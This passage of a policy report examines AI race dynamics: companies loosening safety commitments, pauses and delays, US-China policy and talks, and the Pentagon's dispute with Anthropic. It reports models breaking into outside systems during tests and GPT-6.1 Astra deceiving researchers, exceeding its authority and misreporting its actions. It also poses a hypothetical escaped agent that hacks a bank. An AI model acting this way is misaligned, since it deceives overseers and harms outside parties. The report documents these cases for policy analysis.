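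Drawing conclusions about states is much harder, because none of these studies observed governments making real decisions, and only Intelligence Rising included attacks and treaties. The American missile build-up of the 1960s is a real case, but it involved a leader continuing to race rather than a laggard taking more risks. A government deciding whether a larger lead over China would make China more reckless should give much more weight to what Chinese leaders believe about AGI than to the choices of volunteers playing for £2.

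## Have AI developers cut corners under competitive pressure?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted policies that allow them to be less careful if their rivals are careless. In 2026 they also paused training, withheld a model and delayed another. A company cuts corners only if it takes less care than it would have without a rival, so the reasons for each change matter as much as the change itself. The table lists the main cases in which developers took less care or weakened a promise.

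| Date | Change | Reason the company gave | Did it mention rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level in advance | The promise added needless complexity | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reportedly gave its testers days instead of months | None directly, but it said faster releases needed automated tests | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards after a rival's dangerous release | A careless rival makes the world more dangerous anyway | Yes |
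| April 2025 | OpenAI removed mass persuasion from its main safety framework | Persuasion doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm | No |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek released a model without reporting any safety tests | None | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, even alone, if its safeguards were inadequate | Careless rivals would set the pace, thresholds were unclear and politics had turned against regulation | Yes |

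### Days instead of months

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders about safety. He thought safety had taken second place to "shiny products", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. His complaint was about the company's priorities, so it isn't evidence of which tests OpenAI shortened.

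The Financial Times published more specific evidence on 11 April 2025. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called the new schedule "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) gives the same account, but all three reports are based on the Financial Times article, so they don't independently confirm it.

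Shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, because a model that differs little from the previous one may need less testing. Four days after the article, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Suppose a company used to release one big improvement a year after 26 weeks of testing, and now releases the same improvement in 12 monthly steps. Dividing the same testing effort among the steps would allow about two weeks for each. Testing each step for less than a week would therefore cut the total effort by more than half, unless automation made up the difference.

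The newspaper described testing as less thorough, so its sources apparently thought automation had not made up for the shorter testing time. But testers unhappy with their deadlines are more likely to talk to a journalist, and it isn't clear which dangers the shorter tests missed.

City AM blames the cuts on OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI said it sped up testing to speed up releases, which could also be an effect of competition. Competition did change OpenAI's priorities in December 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and moved staff to improving ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat GPT-5 on important benchmarks. However, the projects that lost out, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*, were advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant, not safety work.

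### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability in one of these areas could make an existing danger much worse, so OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" ability could create a new kind of danger, so it also needs safeguards during development.

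The April 2025 version added a clause that applies if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only after rigorously confirming the release. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the other developer, sharing information to support this claim.

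In the 2013 race model, teams skip precautions because taking them could let a rival win. The reason for OpenAI's clause is instead that precautions prevent less harm once a rival has released a model that poses the same danger. For example, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help a terrorist with a pathogen if another company's model will help.

This argument is reasonable for misuse but weak for loss of control. If OpenAI's own model escapes, another company's carelessness doesn't reduce the harm. Yet the clause also covers AI self-improvement, where loss of control is one of the main dangers.

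The promise to remain more protective than the other developer stops companies that follow the clause from endlessly loosening their safeguards in response to one another, because none of them may be as careless as the company that triggered the clause. But the least careful developer of a dangerous model could still determine how much the others may loosen theirs. In practice, the requirement to announce any change may be the best protection, since it gives employees, customers and governments a chance to object.

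DeepSeek's V3.2 is the sort of release that might tempt others to use such an argument. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim reports that DeepSeek mentioned no pre-release safety tests in its document on the model. DeepSeek may have done tests and kept the results private. V3.2 is an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Hashim thinks this strengthens the argument for American companies to cut corners too. He also thinks V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, in which case it wouldn't have triggered OpenAI's clause.

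OpenAI also weakened its framework by no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), though it didn't link this change to competitors. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit a framework about severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

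Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting "AI Safety Levels" that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system implicitly required it to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards.

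By then Anthropic had dropped a smaller promise. In 2023 it had said it would define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publishing the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for ASL-4 (Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*). An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. In its change log, the company says that preparing tests a level ahead would add unnecessary complexity because dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels.

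Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), came into force in February 2026 and separated what the company would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. For highly capable models, Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
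- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if it has no clear lead and even one relevant competitor is careless. Race theorists worry about this case most. The policy is also close to what the 2013 model predicts, which is that a leader can take precautions only while it is ahead. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

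Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if it paused while careless developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. But it says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was preparing for future competition, so the policy isn't evidence that any rival had already forced it to skip a test.

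The post announcing the change (Anthropic, 2026) also gives reasons that have less to do with rivals. Anthropic's tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory study was complete. Politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards alone. For example, RAND thinks protecting a model against the most capable states' top-priority operations is currently impossible, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community.

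A company with no rivals would have had these problems too, but it could have stopped and waited for better tests or government help. Anthropic thought waiting would give others the lead. Competition therefore probably contributed to the new policy, and the best evidence for this is Anthropic's own account. The policy is weaker evidence about how Anthropic has behaved, because a company can drop a promise and still do everything it had promised.

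Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy organisation GovAI, call version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the policy's most significant update yet (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has largely replaced hard limits with arguments that only have to convince Anthropic (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

People disagree about whether Anthropic's old policy was ever a firm promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. A promise to be careful can ease competitive pressure only if competitors believe it, and they may now doubt the next one.

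### Are the leaders more careful than the followers?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and existential safety. FLI's website still listed this edition as the latest in early December. The table combines results from NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* and *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

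| Company | Overall grade | Answered FLI's survey? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | Yes |
| Alibaba | D+ or lower | No |
| xAI | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No |
| Mistral | F | No |

(NDTV puts DeepSeek both fifth and eighth, but only eighth fits its F.)

The three companies closest to the frontier have the best grades in FLI's index. This could be because a company with a lead can be careful without falling behind, but there are other possible explanations. The leaders' models are more dangerous, so the leaders have more reason to take precautions. They also tell FLI more, and the graders could give credit only for precautions they knew about. The four companies that didn't answer the survey came in the last four places. Mistral, which releases its models for anyone to modify, says the index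 doesn't suit its way of developing them.

The grades are also low, with no company getting an A in any area. FLI considers all nine companies' efforts to prevent existential threats entirely inadequate. FLI campaigns for stricter controls, so it may grade harshly.

According to FLI, the four companies with the best grades have all recently weakened or abandoned "red lines", dangers at which they had promised to stop development. FLI fears that this will push others to lower their standards. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the leading companies retreated quietly, although Anthropic announced its February change and explained it at length. Even after weakening their promises, the leading companies may still be more careful than companies that never promised to stop.

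### Pauses, withheld models and delays

In December 2025, the same week as OpenAI's code red, Google released its Gemini 3 Deep Think model after delays for safety evaluations. Developers showed more restraint in 2026. That summer, several disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and these incidents prompted some of the measures below.

| Date | Restraint | Main reason given |
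|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Anthropic released Mythos, its strongest model at the time, only to a few trusted organisations | It could reveal security weaknesses to attackers |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model, and two weeks of reinforcement learning | The work had to meet new security requirements |
| September 2026 | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its actions |
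| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed training its next big model by at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment first |

Limiting who can use a model may cost a developer some revenue, but it doesn't necessarily slow development. The developer can still use the model for its own research, and rivals find it harder to copy. A restricted release can therefore help both safety and the developer's lead, so it is weak evidence about whether the developer would sacrifice that lead for safety.

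OpenAI gave up more with its August pauses. It announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities in its Astra model, and stopped any work on it that didn't meet stricter security rules (Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Under OpenAI's framework, it would have to halt all further development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. It hadn't yet classified Astra as Critical, so work that met the new rules could continue.

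Later that month OpenAI said it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning intended for products, and it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that OpenAI temporarily slowed its testing and introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Still, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later, in September.

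OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks in tests. The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI confirmed the cancellation and gave no new date. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety systems department, said the model was better than its predecessor in some respects but failed the company's standards for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Mediafax, *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*).

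The cancellation shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a stronger model in a close race. But businesses don't want software that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing the model. The company had also just launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models, so it had plenty to sell in the meantime.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because customers can't easily see the precautions it was meant to improve. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would postpone pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000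 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

Amodei considers six weeks substantial, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, losing a full six weeks would use up nearly half its lead. It would use up about a fifth of the average seven-month lead over China that Epoch reports. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Anthropic was also short of compute in the third quarter, and the delay may free some for paying customers.

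A six-week delay is also compatible with a tight race. In the earlier conversion of the 2013 model into months, total safety took 24 months of extra work. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader could do six more weeks of safety work for every three weeks added to its lead. Anthropic's delay makes it likely that competition leaves some room for caution, but it doesn't show that a company could stop for a year.

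Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares were up 8 percent, at $99, around the time of the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The company had gone public 11 days earlier, and one day's rise could have many causes, but it is hard to argue that shareholders would have punished any delay.

Amodei still cites rivalry as a reason not to go further. He wrote that a complete pause would be infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that without common safety rules, a cautious company would lose to rivals who ignored the risks. Both companies may believe these arguments, which also serve their interests. Critics such as David Sacks accuse Anthropic of using fear to get rules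 that would hold back its competitors, and Anthropic's November essay included proposals for federal law.

Anthropic may also have found it easier to slow down because OpenAI had already done so, and because Altman had agreed in September that the industry should control its pace. A company that pauses when its rivals are being cautious loses less than one that pauses alone. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January. Extending it after a rival had released a clearly better model would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

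### Is rivalry the cause?

A company might also test its models too briefly because its investors want growth or its founders are impatient to cure diseases. In that case, it would hurry just as much if no rival were close to releasing a model.

Another possibility is that safety work is too expensive. If so, richer companies should generally do more of it, and the index partly supports this, since its leaders are also rich. But cost can't easily explain the F for xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, which has enough compute to rent billions of dollars' worth a month to Anthropic.

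Ignorance probably explains some of the carelessness. Business Today reports that the summer's main incident made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions had been too weak. OpenAI then became more careful, although it still faced competition. If competition had been the only reason for its earlier carelessness, learning about the danger should have made little difference. However, a company in a hurry may be unaware of a danger because it didn't take the time to look for it.

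The effects of weak regulation are harder to separate from those of rivalry because the two work together. A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks its reputation but usually doesn't face a fine. A law that bound every developer equally would penalize carelessness and also keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. If companies became safer after such a law, we wouldn't know which effect was responsible.

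The best evidence would come from comparing how the same company treated similar models under different amounts of competition, as Hill and Stein did with biologists. Researchers would need to know how long the company tested each model, which problems it left unfixed and what its managers knew about rivals' plans. Surprise releases by rivals would be especially useful. If a company cut a planned test from four weeks to one just after a competitor unexpectedly released a better model, its costs, the law and what it knew about its own model would probably not have changed, so rivalry would be the most likely cause. A manager's message ordering the cut for that reason would be nearly conclusive.

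Outsiders rarely see such records, so there is only suggestive evidence that competition has shortened tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, though there is good evidence that it has weakened their written promises. Amodei wants every frontier developer to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees. These evaluators could collect the missing evidence if companies let them see release schedules as well as safety tests.

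## Are the United States and China in a race for AGI?

American officials often say the United States is in an AI race with China, but they could mean any of at least four contests, and a country could win one while losing another.

| Race for | What the winner gets | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | The first AGI, and perhaps a lasting lead | The government makes AGI a goal, concentrates chips on a few huge training runs and keeps the best models secret |
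| Military advantage | Better weapons, intelligence and command | The armed forces buy AI systems, set up units for them and give them more authority |
| Markets | Customers and influence over technical standards | The government promotes AI exports, and companies cut prices or give models away to win users |
| Adoption | A more productive economy | The government sets targets for the use of AI, and ordinary firms meet them |

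China's open-weight models win users abroad and help Chinese firms adopt AI, so releasing them makes sense in a race for markets or adoption. It makes less sense in a race for AGI, because American developers can study the models too, although Chinese developers have less to hide while they are behind. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their models as they caught up, that would be good evidence that China had started to race for AGI.

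### American policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, describes a race for global dominance in AI. It says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It recommends lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power plants, and diplomacy to sell American AI to allies and deny rivals advanced chips. These policies are mostly meant to win markets, military advantage and adoption, and the plan doesn't make AGI a national goal.

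Later documents are similar. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His order compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up science with AI, not to build AGI. A December 2025 order against state AI laws again described a race with adversaries, and said American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. In June 2026 another order began setting up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this process as voluntary, contested and incomplete.

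The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, which makes its aims harder to interpret. In November 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He may only have meant that AI is important, but someone who uses "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense might take this as a declaration that the United States is racing to build it.

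The American race for AGI is mainly between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably compete to build AGI even if China had no AI industry, because each can lose its lead to an American rival within weeks.

### Chinese policy

China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is more specific and mostly about adoption. It sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should be self-reliant in AI and direct the technology towards practical uses.

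China is also competing for influence abroad. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026). Xi has offered to help developing countries develop AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) interprets the BRICS proposal as an alternative to expensive or closed Western systems.

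In August 2026, CNAS examined whether China is pursuing AGI and found a "messy and still-developing mix" of motives. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it isn't the guiding aim of China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

Others believe that China is already racing. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Some evidence supports this view. The founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba have both named AGI as a goal. In April 2023 the Politburo said China should attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot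 that can do many tasks.

CNAS's view fits the public evidence better. Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington lets them buy, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes to China's effort to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A government that expected AGI in two years and thought the winner would dominate the world would probably want every good chip it could get. But a government that expected a ten-year race might still put self-reliance first.

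The public evidence can't rule out a secret Chinese AGI project, and Beijing could also decide to race later. If a Chinese company came close to AGI while pursuing its own goals, the state could take over the project even if it had never planned a race. An American strategy that depends on China not racing should therefore include a way to detect whether China has started.

### The security dilemma

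Two countries can end up in a race even if both would rather avoid one. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz gave the name *security dilemma* to situations where the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. The American chip rules of November 2026 show how this might work in AI:

1. Washington fears cyberattacks that use Chinese models. Bessent calls these models dangerous and thinks the best defence is for American developers to stay ahead.
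2. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres.
3. Beijing can't observe Washington's motives. A rule that protects American hospitals from hackers also holds back China's economy and army. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.
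4. China puts more effort into making its own chips. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that American restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.
5. Washington sees a rival that it will soon be unable to restrain, and has more reason to tighten its rules while they still work.

A hypothetical example shows how reasonable people could become more suspicious at step 3. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to want protection or dominance. In any year, the probability that Washington tightens its controls is 0.6 if it wants protection and 0.9 if it wants dominance. After one tightening, Beijing should put the chance that Washington wants dominance at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. After three consecutive years of tightening, it should put the chance at 77 percent, even if Washington only ever wanted protection.

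Washington could correct this mistake by doing something that a state seeking dominance would rarely do. Suppose a protective state would let Chinese inspectors into its largest data centres with a probability of 0.5, and a state seeking dominance with a probability of 0.1. If Washington let them in, Beijing's estimate of the chance that it seeks dominance would drop from 77 percent to 40 percent. A friendly speech would hardly change the estimate, because either kind of state might give one.

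Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look the same. AI meets the second condition, because a model that finds security weaknesses for engineers to fix can also find them for hackers to exploit.

But the security dilemma may not be the whole explanation. In a pure security dilemma, both sides want only to be safe. The American government openly says it wants dominance in AI, so Beijing can feel threatened without misunderstanding American aims. Washington could still reassure Beijing, for example, that it doesn't intend to use AI for a surprise attack, but it can't truthfully say that it doesn't want to stay ahead.

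### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguish the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of racing and of someone winning. They think the talk could do harm even if nobody is racing, since it encourages people to see other countries as threats and makes caution seem optional. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence for the popular story of a race between the United States and China to superintelligence.

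One could reply that the rivalry would be real even if American officials stopped calling it a race, because China would still want its own chips and both armies would still want better drones. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, well before the American export controls of 2022. The two countries also disagree about Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made.

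This reply is convincing about markets and military advantage, but less so about AGI. A country benefits from selling more software or having better drones whether or not its rival is hurrying. It has much less reason to rush towards a technology that might escape its control unless it thinks someone else will get there first. Talk of a race could therefore matter most for AGI, where there is also the least evidence that both governments are racing.

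We don't know whether it has already had this effect. Chinese officials read American policy documents, and a proposal for an American Manhattan Project would help anyone in Beijing who wanted money for a Chinese one. AGI may be rising among Beijing's priorities for this reason, or just because AI has become much more capable.

### Rules, lobbying and the White House accord

Governments can't race without developers, and the American government has several ways to influence them, including regulating them less. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". According to Frudd, Trump told Fox News soon afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if regulation destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

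Companies also bring up China when they want something from Washington. In its March 2025 submission for the Action Plan, OpenAI argued that the AI race would be effectively over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones couldn't use copyrighted works. It also asked for federal protection from state AI laws. Anthropic and Nvidia both cite China when they lobby on chip controls, though Anthropic wants them tightened and Nvidia wants them loosened. At least one of them must be wrong about what helps the United States, so officials should ask for evidence that a policy would affect the competition with China.

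The government's main alternative to new laws is an accord that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

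An accord between rivals could ease the pressure to cut corners, but each signatory has to trust the others to keep a promise they can break without penalty. The accord also doesn't bind Chinese developers, so a company that broke it could still use China as an excuse.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government is also a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Each contract's maximum is only about 1 percent of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter, but the Pentagon can tell its many contractors which AI to avoid.

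In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

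Hegseth relied on two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled against the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. She called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026)). In September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law, two to one. The majority decided that this law, which covers risks from "any person", doesn't require hostile intent (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)).

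The government told the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The government feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. The majority found this fear reasonable, but the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

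Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Two days after the government's filing, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider ban than the two restrictions the court described (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

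Competition with other countries probably contributed to the dispute. In his January strategy, Hegseth called military AI a race that speed would win, and judged moving too slowly to be riskier than imperfect alignment. But the Pentagon might want control over its software even without a rival, and it was using Claude in a war with Iran, not China.

The appeals court's reasoning could affect how developers train their models. The majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. Developers train models to refuse some requests for safety reasons, but a refusal can now count as a security risk, so a company that wants military contracts has a reason to train its models to refuse less. Anthropic could afford to say no because it had plenty of other customers and went public while the dispute continued, but a smaller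 company might have given in.

### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing also spent much of 2026 talking about AI.

| Date | Event | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump visits Beijing | The leaders agree to hold government talks on AI |
| September | First round of talks | The teams exchange views on risks and benefits |
| 25 September | Both governments announce the results of Xi's visit to Washington | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
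| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | A spoken understanding on human control of military AI |
| 27 November | Date set for the next round of talks | |
| December | G20 summit in Miami | Fourth meeting between Trump and Xi expected |

In September, the US and Chinese governments described the same agreement in different terms. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" (both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

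Economic officials run the new talks. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. In an earlier attempt in 2024, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Bessent and He know each other from trade negotiations, which may help, but neither is responsible for the military or for testing AI models. Asia Society says that no single American institution is clearly in charge of evaluating models or discussing AI risk with other countries, and that China has a similar problem.

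The understanding on military AI is the least certain result. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

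Even a written rule might achieve little unless it was specific. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target takes part in the decision but may add little judgment. The US military also wants to act faster, and in September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

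The talks may do more good on narrower subjects. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Brookings likewise recommends regular meetings between technical experts instead of a negotiation over concessions. Better safety tests would help both countries, though a rival might also learn how to build dangerous abilities from a detailed test for them.

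The incident channel addresses a danger that also worries Chinese experts. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, warns that a government could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Without a channel, Beijing might assume that the American government was responsible for the attack. With one, Washington could explain what had happened and help stop the agent. But Beijing would have to believe the explanation, which a real attacker might also give, and Washington could warn Beijing only after the company had noticed and reported the escape.

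## Which strategies suit which conditions?

Writers on AGI have proposed at least five ways to get through the competition between developers and between states. Each would work only under certain conditions, such as a long American lead or inspectors who can find hidden chips.

### Win the race, then spend the lead

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence well before China and to use part of their lead for safety. In Situational Awareness, he imagines the leader pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion, or moving much of its compute to alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits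 on the spread of dangerous AI. His precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which the United States helped other countries use nuclear technology peacefully.

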